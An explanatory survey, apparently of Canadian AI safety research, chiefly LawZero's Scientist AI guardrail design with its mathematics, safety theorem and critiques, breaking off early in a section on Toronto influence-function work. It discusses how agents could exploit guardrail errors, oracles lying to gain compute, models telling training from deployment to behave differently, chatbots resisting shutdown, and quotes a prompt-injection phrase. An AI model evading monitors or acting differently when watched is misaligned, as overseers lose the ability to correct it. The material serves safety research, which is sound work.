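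Bengio accepted government support willingly. He has argued that Canada must join with like-minded democracies to build and regulate AI, or face domination by the United States, China and their technology companies, according to The Logic's *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*. He also sits on the federal AI advisory council, so he works closely with Ottawa. LawZero's phrase about government pressure is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it is easier to defend if it means protection from any single government's short-term demands. The terms of the agreement would largely settle how well LawZero is protected, especially who owns the results, whether LawZero needs permission to publish them, and on what grounds the governments can stop paying.

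University researchers also depend heavily on public money, but they have a protection that LawZero may lack. Canada's research councils generally use panels of academics to decide which proposals deserve grants, so a minister who dislikes a professor's conclusions can't easily cut off her funding. LawZero's funding came through an alliance that two ministers negotiated, and it is not clear whether independent scientists reviewed the proposal before the ministers announced the money.

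## How Scientist AI is meant to work

LawZero devotes its staff and money to one idea, that a machine could understand the world extremely well without having goals of its own. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), a recorded talk, Bengio argued that Scientist AI should work similarly to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where a ball will land but have no preference about the result.

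The design has two main versions. Bengio and 12 colleagues, most of them at Mila, published the first in February 2025, before LawZero existed. LawZero published the second, which is much more mathematical, in mid-2026. In this version, a program rewrites the source texts, a neural network called the Predictor learns from the rewritten texts, and ordinary code decides which of the Predictor's answers to release.

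### The February 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) starts by separating intelligence, the ability to understand the world, from agency, the ability to change it in pursuit of goals. Humans have both, and AI companies are trying to build systems that do too. Bengio and his colleagues argue that intelligence alone could deliver many of the benefits people hope for from AI, including faster scientific progress.

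Scientist AI has two parts. A "world model" generates theories that could explain the available data, and an "inference machine" uses those theories to answer questions. For example, if a doctor asked whether a drug would help a patient, the world model might generate one theory that the symptoms come from an infection and another that they come from an immune disorder. The inference machine would calculate how likely the drug is to help under each theory and give more weight to the more plausible one. The answer would be a probability, so the doctor could see how uncertain it was.

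Scientist AI has three proposed uses. Scientists could use it to generate hypotheses and design experiments. It could check the actions that AI agents propose and block the dangerous ones. It could also help researchers build more intelligent systems safely, a job its designers consider especially dangerous to give to agents.

LawZero later wrote a non-technical overview, which breaks agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. According to LawZero's *Research*, the aim is to increase intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances. The 2025 paper argued for this idea without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply the definitions and state what each part of the system would have to do.

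### Rewriting the sources

Bengio thinks current models misbehave partly because they learn to imitate human writing. He proposes changing the training data so that models treat text as evidence about the world rather than something to imitate. He used to call this stage a "truthification pipeline". The 2026 paper calls it contextualization.

Suppose a builder's website states that a bridge is safe. The rewriting program would record that on this date the builder said the bridge is safe. That record is true even if the bridge is about to collapse. Every record in the rewritten data is either a "communication act", which reports that someone said something, or a "factual observation", as in these examples:

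| Source | Rewritten record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge is safe", on a builder's website | On 3 March 2026 the builder's website stated that the bridge is safe | Communication act |
| "Hello!", in an email | On 3 March 2026 the sender wrote "Hello!" | Communication act |
| "Red is the best colour", in a blog post | On 3 March 2026 the blogger wrote that red is the best colour | Communication act |
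| A sensor under the bridge | At noon on 3 March 2026 the deck sagged by 31 mm | Factual observation |

Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements are supposed to count as factual observations. Everything else becomes a communication act, with its source, date and place of publication attached. The Predictor can then learn that some sources are more reliable than others.

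The system treats "the bridge is safe" as a latent variable, a statement that is either true or false but that nobody has observed directly. The builder's website might make this claim because the bridge is safe, or because the builder fears a lawsuit. In the 2026 paper's design, the system must consider whether a claim is true whenever it tries to explain why someone made it. This gives the Predictor practice in estimating whether things are true, even on subjects where all the evidence is hearsay. A user can then ask whether the bridge is safe rather than what people say about it.

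Rewriting might also help against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in a document. The system would receive the words "ignore all previous instructions" as a record that somebody wrote them. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, since an attacker could still try to fool the rewriting program.

This stage is the least finished part of the design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for it but gives no algorithm, and the boundary between the two kinds of record is unclear even in LawZero's own examples. The paper gives "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, and LawZero's plain-language guide, *The Case for Scientist AI*, gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Both statements are true, but neither is a single measurement, a program's output or a mathematical proof. Elsewhere, the 2026 paper treats scientists' published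 theories as communication acts, so that the Predictor doesn't have to accept the current consensus. Someone will have to decide which well-established findings count as facts, and the Predictor will treat their choices as true.

Scale is another problem. A competitive system would need a very large amount of text, so a program would have to do the rewriting, most obviously an existing language model. Its mistakes would then become part of the data. The authors expect such errors to be rare and propose quality checks, but nobody can know how rare they will be until someone builds the program.

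### What the Predictor learns

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true if x is true. In LawZero's example, the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of which word comes next, so it can give a false sentence a high probability if people are likely to write it.

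Training should bring Q as close as possible to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities one should hold after updating prior beliefs on the evidence. In the paper's notation:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the rewritten dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data. The prior covers causal models, which are sets of rules for how some facts bring about others. It favours models with short descriptions, much as scientists prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well.

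The bridge shows how the updating works. Suppose the prior probability that the bridge is safe is 90 per cent. The builder would call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe, and 80 per cent of the time if it were not, because the builder wants to avoid trouble. After the builder's statement the probability is

(0.9 × 0.95) ÷ (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91

The builder's statement hardly changes the probability, as it should, because the builder would probably have made it anyway. If a sag of 31 mm has a 2 per cent chance of occurring on a safe bridge and a 50 per cent chance on an unsafe one, the sensor reading then lowers the probability that the bridge is safe to about 30 per cent. If the rewriting program had recorded "the bridge is safe" as a fact, the probability would have been 100 per cent from the start, and no sensor reading could have lowered it.

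Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement a language can express, so a neural network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues don't settle on a formula for the training objective, the measure of error that training reduces, but they require that it reach zero only when Q equals P_n. One approach they draw on penalizes inconsistency. For example, if a network gave a 70 per cent chance that the bridge is both safe and open, but only a 50 per cent chance that it is safe, training would push the two numbers toward consistency.

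The Predictor's target, P_n, is the best conclusion from the data, which may not be the truth. If all the records about a bridge were misleading, P_n would be wrong, and so would a perfectly trained Predictor. More computing power should bring Q closer to P_n, but getting P_n closer to the truth requires better data. The Predictor is described as "honest" in the narrow sense that its answers should depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects an answer might have.

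Training must also follow a rule called consequence invariance, which LawZero's safety proof relies on heavily. The developers must never adjust the Predictor, or choose between trained versions of it, according to what happened after it gave an answer. Otherwise, they could reward it for making its own predictions come true, like a footballer who earns points for correct forecasts, predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The developers can add what happened after an answer to the data for a later Predictor, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor also keeps no memory of earlier questions, which makes it harder for it to carry out a plan over many answers.

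Most organizations without a large budget start from an existing language model, but the Predictor's developers can't, because it may train only on rewritten data. The 2026 paper allows experiments that continue training an existing model on rewritten data, but only to provide evidence about the method, not to produce the finished system.

### Quick answers and explained answers

The Predictor can answer a question in two ways. The quick way is a single pass through the neural network, which the authors compare to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. A quick answer may be wrong when the question is unlike anything in the training data.

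The slower way, the counterpart of Kahneman's System 2, uses a second model called the Explainer. The Explainer generates statements that might be relevant to the question, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is to be true. The system then averages the answers over many combinations of these statements being true or false.

Imagine that an engineer asks whether the bridge will carry a 40-tonne truck, and the quick answer is 95 per cent. The Explainer proposes the statement "the main cable has corroded". The Predictor gives this a 30 per cent chance. It also estimates that the bridge would carry the truck with probability 60 per cent if the cable has corroded and 99 per cent if it has not. The slow answer is

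0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.87

The sum is easy with one extra statement, but dozens would create too many combinations to add up, so the system would sample some combinations at random, in proportion to their probability, and average the results.

The gap between 95 and 87 per cent is an inconsistency that training could reduce. The engineer would also learn the reason for the lower number and could inspect the cable. In the paper's example, a sketch of a proof can justify more confidence in a mathematical conjecture than a glance at the conjecture would.

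The Explainer only proposes explanations and the Predictor scores them, so a persuasive but false explanation should get a low probability. This protects less well against explanations that leave something out. If the Explainer never proposed corrosion, the slow answer could be as overconfident as the quick one, and the explanation would look complete.

### Where the method comes from

The Explainer has to find a few good explanations among a practically unlimited number, a problem Mila researchers had worked on for years. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for instance by adding atoms to a molecule or arrows to a causal diagram. Training makes the probability of producing each object proportional to its score. If three candidate explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1, the network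 should produce them about 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary reinforcement learning system would tend to settle on the highest-scoring explanation.

This suits Bayesian reasoning because an explanation's score can be its prior probability multiplied by how well it predicts the data. The network then samples explanations roughly according to their posterior probability, without adding up the scores of all possible explanations. Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied the method to causal diagrams in 2022, and the 2026 paper cites their work as an early implementation of training toward a posterior. In 2024 Edward Hu and colleagues used it to make a language model sample chains of reasoning, which the 2026 paper compares to the Explainer. LawZero could use a GFlowNet for the Explainer, but the 2026 design doesn't require one.

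The guardrail also has a predecessor in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which Bengio, Michael Cohen and others published in August 2024. The paper addresses how to judge a risky action when several theories of the world fit the evidence. Suppose a theory with a 95 per cent posterior probability puts the chance of harm at 0.1 per cent, and a theory with a 5 per cent posterior probability puts it at 40 per cent. The weighted average is about 2 per cent. The paper suggests instead using a pessimistic but still plausible theory, which here might mean acting as if the risk were 40 per cent.

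That is safer, but it may block a lot, because there is usually some plausible theory in which something goes wrong. The 2026 guardrail uses the averaged probability, and whoever sets the threshold decides how cautious to be.

### The guardrail, with numbers

The Predictor has no means of withholding an answer, however dangerous it is. That job belongs to the scaffold, ordinary computer code that people can read and audit. The designers write down in words the harmful event H that they want to prevent. For each question, the scaffold then does the following:

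1. It gets the Predictor's answer, q.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely H is if the system releases q.
3. It asks how likely H is if the system stays silent.
4. It converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first.
5. If the difference reaches a threshold, α, it returns "noprediction" instead of q.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). An event with an even chance has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds become more negative as events become rarer. If the probability of harm is 0.001 when the system stays silent, the log-odds are about −6.9. If releasing the answer raises the probability to 0.02, they are about −3.9. The excess is 3.0, so a threshold of 2 blocks the answer. With the same starting risk and threshold, the scaffold would release any answer that kept the probability of harm below about 0.0073.

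In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that telling the user would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction".

Log-odds are useful for rare disasters because an increase from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as a large change, though it adds less than a tenth of a percentage point. They are less suitable when the danger is already high. If harm had a 20 per cent chance without the answer and a 50 per cent chance with it, the excess would be only 1.4, and a threshold of 2 would let the answer through. Designers could sensibly deal with this by also limiting the total probability of harm.

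Small risks can also add up. Ten answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all stay below a threshold of 2. If the increases added together, the probability of harm would rise from 0.1 per cent to about 13 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the problem and set a separate limit for the combined risk from all of a system's answers. They suggest that a scaffold could keep a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

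The rule assumes that refusing to answer is safe. That is reasonable for a question about toxins, but a hospital system that refused to warn a nurse about a drug interaction could kill a patient. According to the paper, such cases need a different threshold. An AI agent would also need a safe default action, because stopping halfway through some tasks, such as landing an aircraft, is worse than finishing them.

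The same arrangement could supervise an agent built by someone else. The agent would propose an action, such as copying its own files to another server, and the scaffold would use the Predictor to estimate how much the action would raise the chance of H. One of the paper's examples of H is people losing the ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The agent would not need to be trustworthy, because it would not make the final decision. But every check needs at least two estimates of harm, and each slow answer involves many passes through the network. Checking thousands of actions a day might take a lot of computation, so LawZero would probably have to reserve the slow method for the riskiest ones.

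### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some predictions change the events they describe. If a respected system predicted that a bank would probably fail, depositors might withdraw their money and cause the failure. To avoid this, the 2025 proposal has the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no influence. Its forecast would then be correct for that world but might be wrong for the real one, where people read it.

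In the 2026 version, releasing a prediction counts as an action with effects that the Predictor can estimate. The scaffold searches for a prediction that will still be right after people have seen it. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 2 per cent plus half the chance the system publishes. Publishing 2 per cent would make the real chance 3 per cent, while publishing 4 per cent would make it 4 per cent, so 4 per cent is the consistent forecast.

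Sometimes several numbers are consistent, as when a bank will survive if people expect it to and fail if they don't. The scaffold then has to choose one, and the researchers allow it to prefer the one with the lower risk of harm. This is a decision, even if a small one, about how the future should go. They accept it because the rule for choosing would be in the code, where people could read and change it, rather than hidden in a neural network.

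### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor, a rewritten dataset or a test of the guardrail. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), only proposes experiments on the paper's assumptions.

One proposed test is to ask a trained Predictor for the probability that the bridge is safe and the probability that the builder said so, and check that it distinguishes between them. Another is to ask the same question in French, or in different words, and see whether the probability changes. Researchers could also test the Predictor on subjects where nearly all the training data consists of people's claims. If its "true" meant "often said" on those subjects, the rewriting would have failed.

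Another untested claim is that the method doesn't reduce ability. The argument is that the rewritten data keeps everything in the original text and adds labels, so a Predictor should be able to match a language model with the same data and computing power. It's plausible that the rewritten data keeps everything, but a network may not learn as efficiently from the new format, and companies have spent years improving the training of ordinary language models.

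The only experimental study on LawZero's list of research concerns existing models. Damiano Fornasiere, Mirko Bronzi, Spencer Kitts and colleagues interfered with the internal signals of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. While a model processed one of several sentences, they either switched off some of the signals, a technique called dropout that developers have used in training, or added random noise. Then they asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to tell dropout from noise.

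The result matters because developers use dropout in training and sometimes add noise when a model is in use. The researchers raise the possibility that a model that could tell the two apart might be able to tell whether it was in training, and could in principle behave better then than it would later. Answering a multiple-choice question about a disturbance is very different from exploiting one, and the study provides no evidence that Scientist AI works. LawZero's list omits the 2026 paper, so it may be missing other work too.

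LawZero intends to train parts of the system using computing power that NVIDIA donated. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The first would be a guardrail for other companies' AI systems, such as Claude and Gemini.

In July, LawZero had not yet decided what form that product would take. Catherine Saine, its vice-president, told Patriquin that the organization saw "multiple pathways". It might work with companies such as Cohere to build its method into their models, or eventually offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT and Claude. A guardrail based on an existing language model might be useful and would be much quicker to build than a Predictor trained from scratch. But the 2026 paper's safety argument would not cover it, because the model would already have learned from ordinary human text.

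Bengio now wants to build more than a system that only answers questions. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026, he believes the same honest Predictor can be turned into a capable agent and keep its safety guarantees. LawZero describes agents built on the Predictor as a current research direction, but the published safety argument covers only the Predictor.

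## The safety argument for Scientist AI and the objections to it

A perfect copy of the Bayesian posterior would have no hidden aims, but no training run will produce one. LawZero's safety argument therefore concerns which imperfect neural network training is likely to produce. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to yield a Predictor whose mistakes combine to cause a disaster. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Bengio said informally that the protection covers any harm that a network with random settings could cause only by incredible luck.

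### Training that ignores consequences

AI safety researchers have long discussed building an "oracle", a system that only answers questions, but the difficulty is how to train it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that an oracle rewarded for accurate forecasts could do better in the long run by lying to people to get more computing power. It could also make the world easier to predict, for instance by getting everyone killed.

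LawZero's remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which nothing that happens after a prediction may shape the Predictor. Developers may not, for example, try two versions for a month and keep the one whose forecasts came true more often. They have to choose by how well each version fits the existing data. They also may not reward a Predictor for consequences that somebody expects or wants. The Predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, which it must do to serve as a guardrail.

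Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. They relabel the random events of the future, so that every coin that would have landed heads lands tails, while the past and all the prior probabilities stay the same. A training process is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. A process that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would fail, because it would favour one over the other.

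In one of their examples, a counter moves up or down at random, and the Predictor's published forecasts can shift the odds. A Predictor that always pulled the counter toward +5 would violate the symmetry, since its mirror image would pull toward −5, but one that pulled toward 0 would satisfy it, since 0 is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many, but not all, ways of steering the world. The researchers concede that the symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour and that they have not fully worked out how it relates to the plain-language rule.

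### Theorem 5.26

The theorem concerns H, the harmful event that the guardrail is meant to prevent. Each Predictor Q has a residual risk, a(Q), which measures how much using Q behind the guardrail raises the chance of H over a whole deployment:

a(Q) = (log-odds of H with Q in use) − (log-odds of H if the system never answers)

Negative values count as zero. The probabilities come from P_n, the ideal posterior. A Predictor is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit people have to choose. If H would have a 0.1 per cent chance anyway and the limit is 1, a Predictor is dangerous when it raises the chance above about 0.27 per cent.

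Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far each one is from P_n. Within a band, the Predictors are about equally wrong overall but wrong about different things. Two quantities describe the danger:

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, counted among networks with random settings, before training.
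- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction of any band.

Theorem 5.26 states that at every training step t,

ν_t(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

where ν_t gives the probability of each Predictor that training might have produced by that step. In words, the chance of having a dangerous Predictor is no greater than the dangerous share of the worst band at the start, multiplied by the most that training can increase such a share. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

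The proof takes only a few lines. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall chance is a weighted average of those shares, so it can't be higher. Most of the work is in the assumptions:

| Assumption | Why the argument needs it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A single finite C_bad holds for every band and training step, and training never reaches networks that had no chance of occurring at the start | The proof requires it | An assumption about training |
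| R_shell is very small | Otherwise the limit is too high to be useful | An informal argument that disasters require many coordinated mistakes |
| C_bad is not large | Otherwise training could make rare dangers common | Consequence-invariant training contains no direct signal that favours dangerous Predictors |
| The loss is zero only at P_n, and training gives a minimum weight to questions about harm | Mistakes about harm must raise the loss | A requirement on a design that LawZero has yet to complete |
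| The prior and the data are neutral | Someone could otherwise choose them so that P_n itself led to harm | An assumption |
| P_n is safe behind the guardrail over the whole deployment: a(P_n) ≤ A_safe | The target of training must itself be safe | Designers must check or assume it for each use |

The theorem is correct but provides little assurance of safety by itself. Its proof does not use consequence-invariance, so an ordinary reinforcement learning system could satisfy the same inequality with an enormous C_bad. Once C_bad × R_shell is greater than 1, the bound is uninformative, since no probability exceeds 1. The safety argument therefore depends on the two quantities being small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either one directly.

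R_shell is especially hard to estimate for the bands that matter most. It refers to networks with random settings, and a random network as accurate as a well-trained one would be too rare to expect to find by sampling. The researchers suggest borrowing methods from statistical physics and having testers search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

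A simpler argument may persuade readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. As computing power grows, the Predictor should approach P_n, so if P_n is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor eventually will be too. This is reasonable, but no real training run reaches that limit, and the theorem is meant for the imperfect networks that training produces before then.

### Twenty mistakes with one cause

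Dangerous Predictors should be rare because a disaster should require many mistakes that fit together. Suppose an agent needs twenty steps to build a weapon, and the plan succeeds only if a guardrail underestimates the risk of every step. If the Predictor underestimates each risk with probability 0.1, and the errors are independent, the chance that it underestimates all twenty is 0.1^20, or 10^−20.

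Training might also leave the Predictor with one false belief that produces all twenty errors, for example that orders from registered companies are always harmless. If the chance of this is 0.01, the chance of twenty errors is at least 0.01, which is 10^18 times higher than if the errors were independent. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such a belief would far exceed the chance of twenty independent errors. The argument therefore depends on no shared cause having a significant probability.

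In a more dramatic example from Bengio and colleagues, a chatbot seriously harms the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each user. If each error had a 1 per cent chance and the errors were independent, the probability of this harm would be 10^−20,000. They call the figure illustrative and correctly note that the theorem does not assume independence, but examples like this do much to make a tiny R_shell seem plausible.

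Independence between answers is a poor assumption for a neural network, which uses the same parameters to answer every question. An online commenter on the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues raised a related worry that wherever the system's model of the world is wrong, consistent errors could act like persistent goals, even if the system had no hidden aim.

The 2026 paper has a more detailed version of the theorem that partly addresses the problem. It limits the dangerous share of a band to

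exp(K + K₀ + log N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, so dΨ, which represents the rarity of dangerous Predictors, could be enormous. N is the number of different patterns of error that could lead to H. K₀ measures how much the random starting point favours dangerous Predictors, and K measures how much training might favour them by accident. But Ψ can fall sharply if the dangerous errors barely raise the training loss, as could happen with a shared false belief.

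The researchers have a good reply for many such beliefs. A Predictor that treated every registered company as trustworthy would be wrong about past cases in which registered companies misused chemicals. Its answers might also contradict one another, which training penalizes, and the Explainer's output might include the belief, where an auditor could see it. This protection is weaker when the false belief concerns a subject with few records, because little in the data would contradict it. Nobody has measured how often trained networks share errors of this kind, so there is no basis yet for a number as small as those in the examples.

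### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem is about a Predictor that acts as though it had harmful aims. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The informal argument does not apply to harms that one ordinary mistake could cause, such as the release of a toxin recipe after a single wrong estimate, because those harms require no coordination.

The theorem also doesn't cover hazards that are missing from the data, because it uses P_n to define what counts as dangerous. Suppose a factory asks about a new solvent whose vapour is poisonous, but nothing in any record suggests this. P_n would rate the solvent as safe, and so would a perfectly trained Predictor, so the theorem would hold even though the workers would be poisoned.

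The safety argument also does not cover misuse. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a small group using AI to gain dictatorial power is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent loss of control. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), LawZero's non-technical overview, proposes restricting access to the system and blocking questions about how agents behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make a drug.

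The choice of H and A_safe is a matter of values that can't be settled mathematically. A stricter limit makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which can raise R_shell and weaken the guarantee. Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm good enough to withstand a system optimizing against it would arguably solve the alignment problem. They reply that their H can be imperfect because nobody trains the Predictor to pursue or avoid it, and that the Predictor should consider several readings of an ambiguous definition. Considering several readings works for vague wording, but not for a kind of harm that the designers never thought to include.

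### Beliefs that never reach the surface

In 2021 Paul Christiano and two colleagues described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". A capable model may have computed the correct answer to a question but output the answer a person would give. LawZero's design partly avoids this problem, because users can ask whether a statement is true rather than what people say about it.

Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since a network could also contain beliefs that it never puts into words. They consider whether training could create a hidden planner inside the network. They argue that, to do harm, the planner would have to show itself in the explanations or keep giving wrong answers about risk, which would raise the loss. The claim about loss may be too optimistic, because a few thousand wrong answers among billions of possible questions would raise the average loss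 very little. The minimum weight on questions about harm would help, but the researchers leave its size to the designers.

### Predictions still change the world

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the 2025 proposal, argues that a system with no goals of its own can still give dangerous answers. For example, someone might ask how to cure cancer and receive a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it.

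The later design partly answers this objection, because its Predictor returns probabilities instead of plans. Other software could still write the plans and use the Predictor to rank them, so the guardrail would have to recognize when a plan was likely to lead to H. LawZero is right that influencing the world is different from having a goal, and its training rule removes the reward for influence, but that influence could still be harmful.

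The guardrail also needs accurate estimates of the effects of various possible answers, most of which the system will never give. Fornasiere and colleagues call this an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect the outcome, and adding the results to the training data. That might teach the Predictor that forecasts have effects, but it would teach it little about how millions of voters would react to an election forecast from a machine they trust.

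### From predictor to agent

Anyone with a good Predictor could write a short program that turns it into an agent. The program would query the Predictor for the probability that each of a thousand possible actions would achieve some goal, then carry out the one most likely to succeed. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero intends to build agents in roughly this way, with a second query for the probability of harm.

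A search for the best-scoring actions can also find the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A clever agent would have better odds than one that picks harmful actions at random.

Bengio's answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, so that the agent learns to avoid questions on which the guardrail is unreliable. This is plausible for agents that LawZero trains itself, though the published theorem doesn't cover them. He told the interviewer that the situation is "hopeless" for a guardrail facing a fully adversarial agent.

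That concession matters for LawZero's planned guardrail, which is meant for AI systems trained by other companies. If a company used the guardrail's verdicts as feedback while training its agent, the agent might learn which harmful actions the guardrail approves. LawZero could try to limit this by having the guardrail reject actions when its estimates are uncertain. It could also ask companies to keep the verdicts out of their training, but it would have no control over whether they did.

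### Will agents outcompete it?

Some critics doubt that a system unable to act could do good science. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* points out that the same correlation often fits several causal explanations, and that researchers choose between them by running experiments or making causal assumptions. LawZero accepts in its overview that the Predictor would have no drive to run experiments. If two theories explained all past observations equally well, it would average over both.

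This objection is only partly right, because the historical record contains many experiments run by other people, including randomized trials. Bengio says that the system could also learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. For a new question, someone would have to run a new experiment. The Predictor could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between the theories, and a human scientist or the scaffold could then arrange it, subject to the guardrail. LawZero can answer the objection this way, but when the scaffold runs the experiments, the whole system is an agent.

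Speed is a harder problem. A trading firm or an army whose AI acts immediately will often beat one whose AI gives advice and waits for a person to approve it. Bengio's solution is political: he wants a coalition of countries, initially democracies, to agree to develop AI safely and not to use it to dominate others. This could work if the most powerful countries joined, but it means Scientist AI can't win the competition by itself.

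Critics also think the method may arrive too late to matter, Wiblin reported. Bengio plans to release an imperfect guardrail early and use the time gained to develop the full system. He accepted Wiblin's rough estimate that a company would need twice as much computing power to train a monitor as capable as its agent. He suggested that a guardrail could need less because it specializes in predicting harm, but warned that an agent could defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself.

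### Rewriting the sources

The plan to rewrite an enormous amount of text has also drawn scepticism. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that researchers have spent decades trying to construct a formal language that maps onto reality and may never succeed. This objection doesn't apply to the current design, which uses ordinary language and lets the Predictor represent uncertainty about what a sentence means.

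The practical objection is that no team could check billions of statements. Bengio replied that engineers need only decide whether to trust a whole source, such as a database of computer-checked proofs, and that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. Judging whole sources does make the task much more manageable, but his point about errors is convincing only if they are scattered. If engineers trusted a chemical database that systematically understated toxicity, its false records would all bias the Predictor in the same direction. The theorem would not reveal this shared cause of error, because the false records would also make P_n wrong.

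A related doubt concerns human affairs, where almost all the evidence is what people say. The Predictor would learn the format for facts mainly from mathematics, computer programs and scientific data, and then have to use it for questions about psychology or politics. Bengio expects that if this went badly, the system would give probabilities far from 0 and 1, indicating uncertainty. That would be a safe way to fail, unlike confidently treating a common opinion as a fact.

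### Getting companies to use it

A guardrail only helps if companies use it. Bengio thinks they would adopt a method that offered both safety and capability, since it would be in their commercial interest. He believes the obstacle is a lack of attention more than a lack of money, because competition keeps them working on small improvements to their existing methods. Banks and other customers that need reliable systems might be the first to want the guardrail, and public concern or legal liability could put pressure on the rest.

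The commercial argument is reasonable for products, where customers can demand protection. It is less reassuring about the use that worries Bengio most, companies letting untrusted AI systems design the next generation, because that happens inside the companies before any customers are involved. Regulation could cover this use, and Bengio argues that governments would find it easier to require safe methods once a competitive one existed.

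LawZero therefore needs evidence that its method makes models more honest without making them less capable. Bengio described two experiments. In the first, researchers would train a model with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare it with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. In the second, they would continue training a larger existing model on rewritten data, without the mathematical guarantee, and see whether deception declined during training.

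The second experiment has already run into a problem. LawZero found that most of the open models it tested did worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. LawZero would therefore have trouble telling whether its own method had caused a drop in a model's scores after training on rewritten data.

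## Alignment research at the University of Toronto

Alignment researchers at the University of Toronto have mostly studied the kind of AI system that companies already sell, whereas LawZero hopes to build a new kind from scratch. Roger Grosse traces models' behavior back to their training text, and Chris Maddison's group built a simulated world for testing agents. Sheila McIlraith and Zhijing Jin work on goals and cooperation. David Duvenaud, who used to invent machine learning methods, now studies what will happen to people once machines can do most work.

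### Tracing an answer to its source

A chatbot that says it does not want to be shut down may be imitating science fiction, or it may have worked out that it can't pursue its goals once it is off. One way to choose between these explanations is to find out which training documents made the answer more likely.

The direct method would be to add a document to the training data, retrain the model and compare the answers, but retraining a large model for every document would cost far too much. An influence function, a tool from 1970s statistics, estimates the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use this formula:

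influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z for the training document and f for the log-probability of the answer under study. The three factors are:

- **The query's gradient, ∇f(θ):** how much the answer's log-probability would rise or fall with a small change in each parameter.
- **The inverse of the loss curvature, H⁻¹:** how freely each parameter can move. Where the curvature is high, a small move would spoil the model's predictions on many other documents, so one more document hardly shifts the parameter.
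- **The training example's gradient, ∇L(z, θ):** how the model's error on the document changes with each parameter. Training reduces the error, which is why the formula has a minus sign.

A hypothetical model has only two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5, and the query's gradient is 1 for each. Document A's gradients are −4 and 0, and document B's are 0 and −1. A's influence is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4, and B's is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. Comparing only the gradients would rank A above B. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of the document would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7.

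### The approximation

The curvature matrix H has an entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 52 billion parameters, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, more than any computer can store. Earlier researchers avoided storing the matrix by using a method that could take thousands of steps for each query. The largest model they had handled had 300 million parameters.

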